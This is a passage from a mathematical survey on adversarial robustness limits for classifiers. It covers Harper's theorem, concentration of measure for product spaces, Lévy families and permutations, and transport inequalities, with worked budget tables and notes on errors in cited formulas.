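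Raw images are not Gaussian, so that paper applies the method to the output of a pretrained encoder, a network that converts an image into a shorter list of numbers. The encoded data only needs to be approximately a mixture of Gaussians, and the guaranteed accuracy falls gradually as the approximation gets worse. The encoder also must not magnify small changes too much, because the guarantee for the original image depends on how far a perturbation of the image can move its encoding.

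Other constructions use simpler sets. For data near a few low-dimensional subspaces, the 2023 paper reconstructs an input from a small number of training images and predicts from their labels. On handwritten digits, its guarantee covered some perturbations that defeated randomized smoothing, a standard method that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. The 2024 paper assigns an input to the nearest of many axis-aligned boxes. It reports that such boxes are hard to learn for data more complicated than small greyscale images.

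Even when the classes are well separated, finding a robust classifier may take far more data than finding an accurate one. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a problem in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one requires an exponential amount of data. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and similar datasets, the amount of training data was the main factor in how robust the classifiers were.

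## Bit strings and other product data under Hamming distance

Hamming distance ignores the size of each change, so it suits data made of separate symbols and attacks that change a few pixels of an image. When the coordinates are independent, typical inputs are again close to errors, and an attacker needs to change only about √n of the n coordinates.

For n independent fair bits, Harper's theorem shows that no set of strings expands less than a Hamming ball of the same size. Expanding a ball by one flip gives the next larger ball, so proving the theorem for one flip and applying it r times proves it for r flips.

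For set sizes between those of two consecutive balls, an optimal set comes from a list of all strings ordered by their number of ones, with ties broken alphabetically and 1 placed before 0. The first M strings on this list expand least among all sets of M strings. For n = 3 the list is 000, 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111.

### The proof on a cube of eight strings

Among the eight bit strings of length 3, the ball of radius 1 around 000 consists of 000, 001, 010 and 100. Flipping at most one bit in these strings gives every string except 111, so the ball's expansion has seven members. The four strings with an even number of ones (000, 011, 101 and 110) expand to all eight.

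A 1991 proof by Bollobás and Leader turns any set A into the top of the list by a procedure called compression. Compression splits A into the strings with 0 at a chosen position and those with 1 there. Deleting that position leaves two sets of strings of length n − 1, A₀ and A₁. Compression replaces each set with the same number of strings from the top of the list for that length, then puts the deleted position back.

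Compression never enlarges the expansion. Consider the strings in the expansion of A that have 0 in the chosen position. An attacker reaches them either from A₀, by at most one flip elsewhere, or from A₁, by flipping the chosen position. There are therefore at least as many of them as there are strings in the larger of A₁ and the expansion of A₀. After compression, A₁ and the expansion of A₀ are both at the top of the same list, so one contains the other and their union is only as large as the larger one. By induction, we may assume the theorem for length n − 1, which implies that the new A₀ expands no more than the old one. The same argument covers the strings with 1 in the chosen position.

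Each compression moves strings up the list, so the process ends. The resulting set is either the top of the list or becomes the top of the list when one string y is replaced with the string x just above it. In the second case, x and y differ in every position, because if they agreed anywhere, compressing at that position would have fixed the order. A direct check shows that replacing y with x doesn't enlarge the expansion, which completes the proof.

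The even strings 000, 110, 101 and 011 illustrate this process. Compressing at the third position gives 000, 100, 001 and 101, and then compressing at the first gives 000, 100, 010 and 110. No further compression changes this set, which contains 110 but lacks its opposite, 001. Replacing 110 with 001 produces the ball and reduces the expansion from eight strings to seven.

### The constants for fair bits

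Since the number of ones has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2, a ball of probability Φ(a) around the all-zeros string contains the strings with up to about n/2 + a·√n/2 ones. Expanding it by r flips raises this cut-off by r, or 2r/√n standard deviations. For an error region with probability μ(E) = Φ(a) and large n, Harper's theorem becomes

μ(E_r) ≥ Φ(a + 2r/√n), approximately.

This is the Gaussian bound with distance measured in units of √n/2, and *An isoperimetric inequality for Hamming balls and local expansion in hypercubes* (2018) accordingly describes Harper's theorem as a discrete analogue of the Gaussian inequality. To raise the risk from μ to μ′, an attacker needs at most about

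r = √n·(Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ))/2.

Diochnos and colleagues show that 1.17√n bit flips are enough to raise an error rate of 1% to 50%, and 2.34√n to raise it to 99%. The average distance to error is also at most 1.17√n. (Their printed formula for this average is missing a minus sign before Φ⁻¹(μ), but the number is right.) For n = 10,000, these constants give the opening example's 117 flips and approximately its 233.

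An error region is seldom exactly the size of a ball. Suppose it is as large as the set of all strings with fewer than k ones plus a share λ of those with exactly k. Each string with k ones has n − k neighbours with k + 1 ones, and each of those has k + 1 neighbours with k ones. Counting the links between these two layers shows that the neighbours of any share λ of one layer make up at least a share λ of the next. The set of strings within r flips of the region is therefore at least as large as the set of all strings with fewer than k + r ones plus a share λ of those with exactly k + r. Diochnos and colleagues derive this bound from a 1967 result by Nigmatullin.

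The constants 1.17 and 2.34 hold in the limit of large n. For a guarantee at every n, Diochnos and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that the number of ones falls s or more below its mean by exp(−2s²/n). A ball of probability μ must therefore extend to within √(n·ln(1/μ)/2) flips of the middle layer, which is 1.52√n for μ = 1%. Expanding it from half the space to 99% takes at most another 1.52√n flips, for a total of 3.04√n. The average distance is at most 1.53√n. For n = 10,000, the guarantees are 152 flips to reach half the space and 304 to reach 99%, about 30% more than the exact numbers.

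A voting example shows that the exact numbers can't be improved. Suppose 10,000 voters toss fair coins and a motion needs 5,117 yes votes to pass. A classifier that always predicts defeat is wrong 1% of the time, and its error region is a Hamming ball. If the motion fails with s yes votes, an attacker must change 5,117 − s votes to cause an error. A budget of 100 changes is enough for only 37% of outcomes.

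Errors elsewhere are easier to reach. If the motion needs a simple majority and the classifier is wrong only about exact ties, its error rate is 0.8%, and half of all outcomes can be turned into an error by changing at most 34 votes. *Stability for vertex isoperimetry in the cube* (Keevash and Long, 2018) and *Vertex-isoperimetric stability in the hypercube* (2018) prove that a set whose one-flip expansion is nearly minimal must closely resemble a Hamming ball. A classifier can therefore stay close to the limit at every step only if its errors roughly form such a ball.

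### Monotone conjunctions

Diochnos and colleagues also studied a problem in which the errors have a different shape. A monotone conjunction outputs 1 exactly when certain chosen bits are all 1. Let the true labelling c depend on |c| bits and the learned classifier h on |h| bits. If they share m bits, c has u further bits that h lacks, and h has w that c lacks, the error rate is

(2^w + 2^u − 2)/2^(m+u+w).

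The three definitions of a successful attack give three different average distances.

- Under the prediction-change definition, the average is exactly |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|). The classifier almost always outputs 0, and the attacker must turn every zero among its |h| bits into a one. On average, half of them are zeros.
- Under the corrupted-instance definition, the average lies between |h|/4 and |h| + ½.
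- Under the error-region definition, it lies between min(|h|, |c|)/16 and min(|h|, |c|) + 1, unless h = c, when no error exists and the distance is infinite.

The smaller of the two lengths matters in the last case because an attacker can cause an error by making either conjunction true while the other stays false.

The researchers measured the distances for the standard algorithm FIND-S. It starts with the conjunction of all n bits and deletes any bit that is 0 in an example labelled 1. They used n = 100 and 7,232 training examples, enough to guarantee an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. For each of 30 target lengths, they averaged over 500 runs and tested each learned classifier on 10,000 random strings.

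FIND-S recovered targets of up to eight bits exactly. For targets of 20 bits or more, at most one string in a million is labelled 1, so FIND-S almost never received such an example and kept all 100 bits. The table gives approximate average distances derived from the theorems and the lengths of the learned conjunctions. The measurements showed the same pattern.

| Bits in the target | Bits learned | Prediction change and corrupted instance | Error region |
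|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 4 | infinite |
| 20 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 25 |

The first two definitions rank these classifiers in the wrong order. They make the perfect classifier look the most fragile, and in the second row they overstate the distance to a real mistake fivefold. For a target of 20 bits, 21 flips are enough to cause an error from any string, but changing the classifier's output can take as many as 100.

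A second method, the swapping algorithm from Leslie Valiant's work on evolution as a form of learning, produced classifiers that used at most eight bits here. For long targets, all three definitions gave nearly the same distance for these classifiers, about four flips. They were less accurate than those of FIND-S, and it took fewer flips to reach an error, as expected from isoperimetry.

However, neither algorithm came near Harper's limit. With a 20-bit target, FIND-S has an error rate of about one in a million. A Hamming ball of that size would be about 24 flips away on average. The actual errors are 10 flips away, because a region defined by fixing 20 bits is easier to reach than a ball of the same size.

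Parity is a more extreme example of how the definitions differ. Suppose the true label is 1 if the number of ones in some chosen set of positions is odd, and 0 if it is even. Flipping any one of those bits always changes the true label, so, as *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* points out, a perfect classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of 1 at a budget of one flip. A classifier that always outputs 0 has a risk of only ½.

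### How many flips a learner can prepare for

Harper's theorem limits robustness at a given error rate. A learner might avoid this limit by making its error rate extremely small, but that can take a lot of data. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* shows this for monotone conjunctions, which are among the easiest classes to learn when robustness is not required.

Suppose the attacker may flip r = 20 bits and the true labelling is one of two conjunctions of 40 bits each, with no bits in common. A random string satisfies each conjunction with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, so a million training examples will almost certainly all have the label 0, and the learner can't tell which conjunction is the true one. At least half of all strings have 20 or more ones among the second conjunction's bits. From nearly all of these, at most 20 flips make the second conjunction true and leave the first false. The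 two conjunctions disagree on the resulting string, so any classifier is wrong there according to one of them. The classifier's adversarial risks under the two labellings therefore add up to about ½ or more, and at least one of them is about ¼ or more.

A classifier that always outputs 0 has an ordinary error rate of about 10⁻¹² on this problem. For n = 10,000, Harper's theorem would allow a classifier with that error rate to keep its errors about 350 flips from an input on average. The obstacle to robustness at 20 flips is a lack of information about the ground truth, not isoperimetry.

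*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for any constant κ < 2 and large enough n, a learner needs at least 2^(κr) examples to be robust against r flips. This exceeds every polynomial in n if r grows faster than log n. The 2019 paper shows that a polynomial number of examples is enough if r grows no faster than log n. If the true conjunction is short, positive examples are common enough to identify it exactly, and if it is long, the attacker can rarely satisfy it with r flips. The 2019 result also covers biased or slightly dependent bits, as long as the probabilities of neighbouring strings differ by at most a constant factor α.

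Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, use concentration to prove a weaker bound. A robust classifier must have a very low error rate, which for many problems requires many examples. For fair bits, Gourdeau and colleagues state the minimum number of examples as 2 to a power of order r²/n. This bound is informative only for budgets of √n or more, but it applies to any family of labellings in which some pairs differ on a small enough share of strings.

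The positive result extends to k-decision lists, which test conditions on at most k bits each, in order, and output the label attached to the first one that holds. Gourdeau and colleagues prove a kind of reverse isoperimetric inequality. Two such lists disagree on a union of sets with simple logical descriptions, and if such a set is rare enough, inputs within log n flips of it are rare too. An ordinary learner with a low enough error rate is therefore also robust. The number of examples needed is polynomial in n, but for k = 2 and fair bits the degree of their polynomial is on the order of 30,000. They leave open whether every efficient ordinary learner is robust against log n flips in this way when the bits are fair.

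*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* summarises the largest number of bit flips that efficient learners can withstand. The limit is of order log n for conjunctions and decision lists. It is n for parities and, with fair bits, for majority votes, because a learner can identify these functions exactly, leaving no errors for an attacker to find.

All these guarantees assume something about the distribution. Suppose the first two bits of every input are equal and the true label is one of them. A learner cannot tell which one from any amount of data, and it will make no ordinary errors whichever it picks. But flipping one of the two bits makes them differ, so any classifier has an adversarial risk of at least ½ under one of the two possible labellings. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* extends this argument to every nontrivial class of labellings, with a distribution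 that covers all strings.

Letting the learner make queries helps only in some cases. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) considers a learner that can ask for the true labels of strings near its training examples. For conjunctions and fair bits, it still needs a number of queries exponential in r. A stronger query asks whether the classifier is right everywhere within some distance of an example, and returns a misclassified string if there is one. If that distance equals the attacker's budget, efficient robust learning becomes possible for many classes under any distribution. If it is smaller, this is impossible in general, even for monotone conjunctions.

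### Any independent coordinates

Harper's theorem requires fair bits, but a similar bound holds for any product measure. The coordinates can be biased bits, letters, pixel values or even the labelled examples in a training set, as long as they are independent. For any set S of positive probability,

μ(S_r) ≥ 1 − exp(−r²/n)/μ(S).

Shafahi and colleagues prove this for the cube by a method of Talagrand's that works for every product measure. Let f(x) be the number of coordinates that must change to bring x into S. The main step is to show that, for every t > 0,

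average of exp(t·f) ≤ exp(n·t²/4)/μ(S).

The proof is by induction on the number of coordinates. For each value ω of the new coordinate, let S(ω) be the set of values of the other coordinates that combine with ω to give a point of S. Let B be the union of these sets. From a point whose new coordinate is ω, one can reach S by keeping ω and moving the other coordinates into S(ω), or by moving them into B and then changing the new coordinate, which adds at most 1 to the distance. By the induction hypothesis, the average of exp(t·f) is then at most exp((n−1)t²/4)/μ(B) times the average over ω of min(e^t, 1/g), where g = μ(S(ω))/μ(B).

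The curve 1/g lies below the line joining its values at g = e^(−t) and g = 1, so min(e^t, 1/g) ≤ 1 + e^t − e^t·g. The average of g is ḡ = μ(S)/μ(B). Multiplying the average of the right-hand side by ḡ gives (1 + e^t − e^t·ḡ)·ḡ, which is at most (1 + e^t)²/(4e^t) = cosh²(t/2) ≤ exp(t²/4). Dividing by ḡ and combining the factors gives the claim.

By Markov's inequality, the probability that f exceeds r is at most exp(n·t²/4 − t·r)/μ(S). Choosing t = 2r/n gives the bound.

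A second proof uses McDiarmid's inequality. If changing one coordinate never changes a function f by more than 1, then f falls s or more below its mean with probability at most exp(−2s²/n), and likewise above it. The distance to S has this property. It is zero on S, so points of S lie a full mean below the mean. Hence μ(S) ≤ exp(−2·d(S)²/n), where d(S) is the average distance to S, and

d(S) ≤ √(n·ln(1/μ(S))/2).

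For an error rate of 1% this is 1.52√n, the constant that Diochnos and colleagues found for fair bits at every n, and it now holds for all product measures. Applying the inequality above the mean gives

μ(S_r) ≥ 1 − exp(−2·(r − √(n·ln(1/μ(S))/2))²/n)

for any r beyond that average. Shafahi and colleagues obtain the same formula by adjusting a constant in Talagrand's proof. The table compares the bounds for n = 10,000 and an error rate of 1%.

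| Bound | Applies to | Changes to reach 50% | Changes to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harper, exact | fair bits | 117 | 233 |
| Harper with Hoeffding | fair bits | 152 | 304 |
| McDiarmid | any product measure | 211 | 304 |
| Talagrand, simple form | any product measure | 231 | 304 |

McDiarmid's inequality gives 211 in the third row instead of 152 because it controls the mean distance, and the median could be larger. The last two bounds agree at 99% only because the initial error and the final remainder are both 1%. In other cases McDiarmid's bound is better.

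All such bounds can be very loose when the bits are strongly biased. If each of 10,000 bits is 1 with probability 0.001, two random strings typically differ in only about 20 places, so a guarantee of 211 changes is of little use.

The independence assumption can't simply be dropped. If all n bits are copies of one coin toss, a classifier that is wrong only on the all-ones string errs half the time, yet an attacker starting from the all-zeros string must flip every bit to reach the error. For independent coordinates, Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that about √n changes are enough to defeat any classifier with a constant error rate. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) gives polynomial-time attacks of this kind.

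### Changing a few pixels

Shafahi and colleagues apply the product bound to images in the unit cube. In one example, an attack causes a classifier to label a photograph of an ox "traffic light". When the attack changes every pixel slightly, the distortion is visible in the smooth sky, but an attack that changes only a few pixels can place the changes in the grass, where they are harder to see.

Their theorem uses the same argument as the earlier ones for the sphere and the cube. If the label c covers at most half the cube, the other labels cover at least half, and expanding them by r changes leaves out a volume of at most 2·exp(−r²/n). The density of class c is at most U_c, so with probability at least

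1 − 2U_c·exp(−r²/n),

a random member of the class is either misclassified or within r changes of a point with a different label. The theorem counts each colour value of a pixel separately.

For a class that fills the cube uniformly, U_c = 1. At n = 3,072, changing 128 values, or about 4% of the image, is enough for 99% of the class. At n = 150,528, changing about 893 values, or 0.6%, is enough. As with L2 distance, the guarantee weakens quickly as the class shrinks. At n = 3,072, the share of values rises to 11% if the class fills a cube of side 0.99, 33% for a side of 0.9, and 83% for a side of 0.5.

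This loss can come entirely from measuring volume against the full cube. A uniform distribution on the smaller cube is still a product measure, and shrinking every coordinate doesn't change Hamming distances. If the label covers at most half of the smaller cube, 128 changes are enough, regardless of that cube's side length.

The weaker theorem, which promises only that some member of the class is vulnerable, also has a version for Hamming distance. If the label covers less than half the cube, it is enough for the class to occupy a volume of at least

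exp(−2·(r − √(n·ln 2/2))²/n),

provided that r is at least √(n·ln 2/2). For n = 3,072 and a budget of 307 values, a tenth of the image, the required volume is only about 5 × 10⁻²².

The main theorem gives no guarantee until the budget r exceeds √(n·ln(2U_c)). Since r can't exceed n, the theorem gives no guarantee at any budget once U_c reaches ½·exp(n), as it does for a class that fills a cube of side 0.36. Shafahi and colleagues cite work in which real attacks sometimes succeeded by changing a single pixel. The theorem doesn't explain such attacks, because even for a class that fills the whole cube uniformly, it gives no guarantee for budgets of 46 values or fewer at n = 3,072.

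## Any concentrated space, and normal Lévy families

Each bound so far assumes a particular kind of distribution, such as uniform points on a sphere or independent coordinates. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove a theorem whose only assumption about the data is an upper bound on its concentration function α(r). This function is the largest probability that can lie farther than r from a region with at least half the probability.

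### From a small error region to most of the space

Suppose that μ(E) > α(r₁). Then more than half of all inputs lie within r₁ of an error, and for any further distance r₂,

μ(E_r) ≥ 1 − α(r₂) at r = r₁ + r₂.

The bound α(r) applies only to regions with at least half the probability, and E may have only 1%, so the proof applies it to the set S of inputs farther than r₁ from E. Suppose, contrary to the claim, that at most half of the probability lies within r₁ of E. Then S has at least half the probability, so at most α(r₁) of the probability lies farther than r₁ from S. This includes all of E, so μ(E) ≤ α(r₁), which contradicts the assumption that μ(E) > α(r₁).

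The expansion of E by r₁ has more than half the probability, so α applies to it, and expanding it by another r₂ leaves out at most α(r₂) of the probability. The same argument works for any set of inputs that a defender would like to keep an attacker from reaching, because it doesn't depend on E containing errors.

With the exact α, these two steps give the same distances as before on the segment [0,1] and for standard Gaussian data. With the simpler Gaussian bound α(r) ≤ ½·exp(−r²/2) and an error rate of 1%, the distance needed to reach half of all inputs rises from 2.33 to 2.80, and the distance needed to reach 99% rises from 4.65 to 5.59.

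The theorem also bounds the average distance to error, which is at most (1 − μ(E))·r₁ plus the integral of α(r) from zero to infinity. Mahloujifar and colleagues also measure the average change needed by an attacker who wants to raise the error rate only to some target and can leave the inputs farthest from an error unchanged. For Gaussian data with an error rate of 1%, raising it to 50% takes an average change of at most 0.77 per input, counting the unchanged half as zero. If the attacker could change each input by at most 0.77, the guaranteed error rate would be only 6%.

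### Budgets for normal Lévy families

A normal Lévy family is a sequence of spaces, one for each n, with

α(r) ≤ k₁·exp(−k₂·n·r²)

for constants k₁ and k₂ that don't depend on n. To reach all but a fraction γ of the inputs, we choose r₁ so that this bound equals μ(E) and r₂ so that it equals γ. Any budget above the sum is enough:

r = (√ln(k₁/μ(E)) + √ln(k₁/γ)) / √(k₂·n).

Mahloujifar and colleagues print both logarithms under a single square root, but their proof gives the sum of two square roots, so the printed budget is too small. For Gaussian data divided by √n, k₁ and k₂ are both ½, and the printed formula gives a budget of 3.96/√n for raising an error rate of 1% to 99%. If the errors form a half-space, the attacker needs 4.65/√n.

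The table uses these values of k₁ and k₂ to show how the budget for reaching half of all inputs depends on the error rate.

| Error rate | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.028 | 0.0028 |
| 1/n² | 0.060 | 0.0073 |
| exp(−n/10) | 0.447 | 0.447 |

At a constant error rate, the budget shrinks like 1/√n. If the error rate falls like a power of n, the budget still shrinks, like √(ln n / n). But if the error rate falls exponentially in n, ln(1/μ(E)) grows in proportion to n and cancels the n in the denominator, so the budget stops shrinking.

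A classifier can escape in this way, as the spectral classifier for the concentric spheres showed. On the unit sphere, a cap with probability about exp(−n/10) starts roughly 0.44 radians from the equator in every high dimension, so a classifier whose errors formed such a cap would be robust. At n = 10,000, its error rate would be about 10⁻⁴³⁴.

### Why some budgets grow and others shrink

An attacker needs to change about √n positions in a bit string, but needs to move a distance of only about 1/√n in a normal Lévy family. The difference is one of scale, since Hamming distance runs up to n. A product measure satisfies α(r) ≤ 2·exp(−r²/n). Dividing all distances by n turns √n flips into a distance of 1/√n and the bound into 2·exp(−n·r²), which is the normal Lévy form with k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1.

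The next table compares the budgets for reaching half of all inputs at n = 10,000 and an error rate of 1%, using the best bounds found above.

| Data and distance | Budget | Typical distance between two inputs | Budget as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit sphere, L2 | 0.023 | 1.41 | 1.6% |
| Standard Gaussian, L2 | 2.33 | 141 | 1.6% |
| Unit cube, L2 | 0.93 | 40.8 | 2.3% |
| Fair bits, Hamming | 117 | 5,000 | 2.3% |

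As n grows, the budget on the sphere shrinks, the budgets for Gaussian data and the cube stay constant, and the budget for bits grows. As a share of the typical distance, all four shrink like 1/√n.

The definition of a normal Lévy family doesn't fix the scale of distances. Any sequence of bounded spaces becomes one if we shrink its distances fast enough as n grows, but concentration obtained this way implies nothing about robustness. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that typical distances in the usual examples stay roughly constant. Without such a condition, we must separately compare the perturbation budget with the typical distance.

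### The known families

According to *Topological groups*, families of spaces that arise naturally are typically normal Lévy families. *Quasi-metrics, Similarities and Searches* (2008) gives constants for several of them. The table combines the 2008 paper's bound for rotations with bounds derived in earlier sections.

| Space | Distance | Upper bound on α(r) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit sphere | geodesic | √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)r²/2) |
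| Standard Gaussian | L2 divided by √n | ½·exp(−n·r²/2) |
| Unit cube, uniform | L2 divided by √n | ½·exp(−π·n·r²) |
| Any product measure | Hamming divided by n | 2·exp(−n·r²) |
| Rotations SO(n) | geodesic | √(π/8)·exp(−n·r²/8) |

The uniform distribution on a ball is another example. It resembles the sphere because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface. In 500 dimensions, the outer 1% of the radius contains 99.3% of the volume. *On the geometry of similarity search* also gives products of circles as an example.

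SO(n) is the set of rotations of n-dimensional space, each of which is a matrix with n² entries. Mahloujifar and colleagues measure the Euclidean distance between these entries, which is never greater than the corresponding geodesic distance. For n = 100 and an error rate of 1%, the bound guarantees that half of all rotations lie within 0.58 of an error, while two random rotations are about 14 apart. (One application to neural networks uses this space.)

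The general theorem doesn't require the normal form. *mm-Spaces and group actions* describes a sequence of finite matrix groups, one for each prime p, with the weaker bound C₁·exp(−C₂·√p·r). Solving for r₁ gives ln(C₁/μ(E))/(C₂·√p). For a fixed error rate, r₁ still shrinks as p grows, but it now depends on the logarithm of 1/μ(E) rather than the square root of that logarithm. A classifier can therefore avoid the guarantee with an error rate of about exp(−√p), which is much larger than the exp(−p) needed under the normal form.

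### Permutations

Suppose each input is an ordering of n items, with all orderings equally likely, and the distance between two orderings is the number of positions where they hold different items. An item in one position can't appear in another, so the positions aren't independent and bounds for product measures don't apply.

Ledoux (2001), in *The Concentration of Measure Phenomenon*, handles such spaces by cutting them into pieces in stages, until each piece is a single point. Suppose that at stage i we can match the points of any two pieces cut from the same larger piece, one to one, so that matched points are at most a_i apart. Let ℓ² be the sum of the squares of all the a_i. Then

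α(r) ≤ exp(−r²/(8ℓ²)).

For permutations, stage i fixes the item in position i. If two pieces agree in all earlier positions, but one has item p in position i and the other has item q, then swapping p and q in each ordering maps one piece onto the other and changes exactly two positions. So every a_i is 2, which gives ℓ² = 4n and α(r) ≤ exp(−r²/(32n)). Dividing distances by n turns this bound into exp(−n·r²/32), so permutations form a normal Lévy family.

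To prove the general bound, let A be a region with at least half the probability, and let f(x) be the distance from x to A, or r if that distance is greater. Suppose we reveal the stages of a random x one at a time. Matched points have values of f that differ by at most a_i, so revealing stage i changes the mean of f, given what we know so far, by at most a_i. By a standard inequality for such step-by-step averages, f exceeds its overall mean by s or more with probability at most exp(−s²/(2ℓ²)). Since f is zero on at least half the space and never more than r, its overall mean is at most r/2. At any point at distance r or more from A, f equals r, which is at least r/2 above this mean, so setting s = r/2 gives the result.

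Maurey proved the original theorem for permutations, which *Concentration inequalities with exchangeable pairs* states with the weaker exponent n·r²/64. Ledoux's bound can also be improved by using a sharper form of the inequality for step-by-step averages, which Zhao gives in *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*. This form uses the width of the interval containing the possible means at each stage. That width is at most 2 here, so the probability of exceeding the mean by s is at most exp(−s²/(2n)). *Probabilistic and Geometrical Applications to Graph Theory* (2017) attributes essentially the same constant to Bobkov, Houdré and Tetali. Applying this inequality to the distance from E, as in the proof for product measures, gives an average distance to error of at most √(2n·ln(1/μ(E))).

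A deck of 10,000 numbered cards, half red and half black, shows how tight these bounds are. Suppose a classifier errs when the top half of the deck contains at least 2,558 red cards, which happens about 1% of the time. If the top half contains 2,500 red cards, an attacker needs 58 swaps to cause an error, each changing two positions. The table compares this example with the bounds that hold for every error region of probability 1%.

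| Bound or example | Positions changed to reach 50% | Positions changed to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Maurey's constants | 1,842 | 3,683 |
| Ledoux's constants | 1,214 | 2,428 |
| Sharper inequality | 422 | 607 |
| Red-card example | 116 | 232 |

No valid guarantee can be smaller than the value in the last row. The best available bound is therefore within a factor of four of the optimum, and the true budget grows like √n.

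The same bounds cover bit strings with a fixed number of ones, such as black-and-white images with exactly 3,000 white pixels. We can generate such a string at random by applying a random permutation to one fixed string. Two permutations that differ in d positions produce strings that differ in at most d places, so the distance to error can't be greater than for permutations. *Probabilistic and Geometrical Applications to Graph Theory* uses this method to prove concentration on these sets of strings.

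### Transport inequalities for each class

*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2019) reaches similar bounds by a different method. The condition applies to the distribution μ of each class separately. The paper uses the corrupted-instance definition, under which an attack on a member of class k succeeds if the classifier gives the altered input any label other than k.

The condition is a transport inequality. For any other distribution ν,

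W(ν, μ) ≤ σ·√(2·KL(ν‖μ)).

Here W is the smallest root-mean-square distance that inputs must move to turn ν into μ, and KL is the relative entropy, which measures how much ν differs from μ. The constant σ must be the same for all ν. If ν is μ restricted to a region B, KL is ln(1/μ(B)). So if B holds 1% of a class's probability, inputs need to move a root-mean-square distance of at most 3.03σ to turn the restricted distribution back into the whole class.

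To derive a bound on expansions, let B be the region where the classifier gives a label other than k, and let C be the points more than r from B. We can turn μ restricted to B into μ at a cost of at most σ·√(2·ln(1/μ(B))), and then turn μ into μ restricted to C at a cost of at most σ·√(2·ln(1/μ(C))). The combined move takes every input from B to C, which are more than r apart. Therefore

r ≤ σ·√(2·ln(1/μ(B))) + σ·√(2·ln(1/μ(C))).

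This bound has the same two-root form as the budget for a normal Lévy family, but the proof doesn't have to pass through a region of probability one half. Define the critical budget as

r* = σ·√(2·ln(1/error)),

where "error" is the classifier's error rate on class k. Rearranging gives Dohmatob's theorem. For any r ≥ r*, the share of the class that remains safe is at most exp(−(r − r*)²/(2σ²)). The theorem uses geodesic distance within the set of possible inputs of the class, so the attack never leaves that set.

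For an error rate of 1%, r* is 3.03σ. The bound is still trivial at that budget, and it falls to one half at 4.21σ and to 1% at 6.07σ. Gaussian isoperimetry gives one half at 2.33σ and 1% at 4.65σ. The average distance to error is at most r* + σ·√(π/2). Dohmatob's printed statement of this average omits the factor 2 under the root in r*, but the proof includes it. Without that factor, the formula fails for a Gaussian class whose errors form a half-space with probability 10⁻¹⁰, because the average distance is 6.36σ and the formula allows only 6.05σ.

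Several kinds of distribution satisfy the condition:

- In ordinary flat space, it holds for a density exp(−v) if v curves upwards in every direction at least as fast as for a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For a Gaussian class with unequal variances, σ is therefore the largest standard deviation.
- It holds for the uniform distribution on a closed surface with positive Ricci curvature, which means roughly that neighbouring shortest paths tend to converge, as on a sphere. If the curvature is at least R everywhere, σ = 1/√R.
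- If a class satisfies the condition and a map stretches distances by at most a factor L, the mapped class satisfies it with L·σ. This covers the unit cube and images from a smooth generative model, though L may be large for a deep network.
- Reweighting the density is also allowed. If the largest weight is twice the smallest, σ at most doubles.

The condition in the first case is stronger than ordinary log-concavity, although Dohmatob describes the densities as log-concave. Ordinary log-concavity requires only that v never curves downwards. The density ½·exp(−|x|) on a line is log-concave, but no σ satisfies the condition for it. If the errors are the points beyond t, their probability is ½·exp(−t), so the distance from the middle to the errors grows in proportion to ln(1/μ(E)) rather than its square root.

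For the inner of the two concentric spheres at n = 500, R is 498 and σ is 0.045. With an error rate of 1%, the average distance is then at most 0.192, compared with 0.104 from Lévy's inequality. The transport method's bound is looser, but it applies more widely. Dohmatob also extends the theorem to an attacker who only has to keep the average change below r, and so can change some inputs more than others.

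Dohmatob attacked a convolutional network that classified MNIST digits with 98% accuracy. As the attack budget rose, accuracy fell slowly at first and then steeply, which Dohmatob takes as a sign that the data may be concentrated. The evidence is weak, because a vulnerable network can produce such a curve on any data, and Gilmer and colleagues' half-space shows that some error regions on MNIST are much farther from the data than those of ordinary networks.

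### Spaces that are not concentrated

Suppose the data consists of two clusters, each with half the probability, separated by a distance D. If A is one cluster, its expansion includes none of the other until r reaches D, so α(r) = ½ for every r < D. The general theorem then gives no information about a classifier with a 1% error rate, because all the errors could be in one cluster, leaving every input in the other at least D from an error.

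The concentric spheres are an example, since they are 0.3 apart. The bound for them holds because it treats each sphere separately. If a classifier errs on 1% of each cluster and each cluster is concentrated, most inputs in both clusters are close to an error. For data with well-separated classes, a condition on each class, like Dohmatob's, is therefore more useful than one on the whole distribution.

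High dimension also doesn't help if the data fills only a low-dimensional part of the space. For example, if each image is a uniform shade of grey, with all shades from black to white equally likely, the images lie on a line segment of length √n, so α(r) = ½ − r/√n. For n = 3,072 and an error rate of 1%, the theorem gives a budget of 27, which is more than the average distance of 18 between two random images. A low-dimensional surface can be concentrated too, but then the relevant dimension is that of the surface.

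A classifier on such data can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. An attacker can leave the segment by changing pixels separately, and the classifier may mislabel points just off it. Those points have probability zero, so they add nothing to μ(E), and a theorem about the expansion of E neither implies nor rules out such errors.

One direction with much larger variance than the rest also weakens the guarantee, as it did for Gaussian data. If all pixels share a source of variation, the problem persists however large n is. Suppose every pixel is the sum of independent normal noise with standard deviation 1 and a common brightness, also normal with standard deviation 1. (Ignore the limits on pixel values.) Raising the brightness by 1 moves the image by √n, so the variance in that direction is n + 1, compared with 1 in every perpendicular direction. If a classifier errs only on the brightest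 1% of images, an attacker must be able to move images by about 2.33·√n to cause errors on half of them, which is more than the typical distance between two random images, about 2·√n. Dohmatob's bound still holds, but the guarantee is useless here because σ grows like √n.

### Recent general theory

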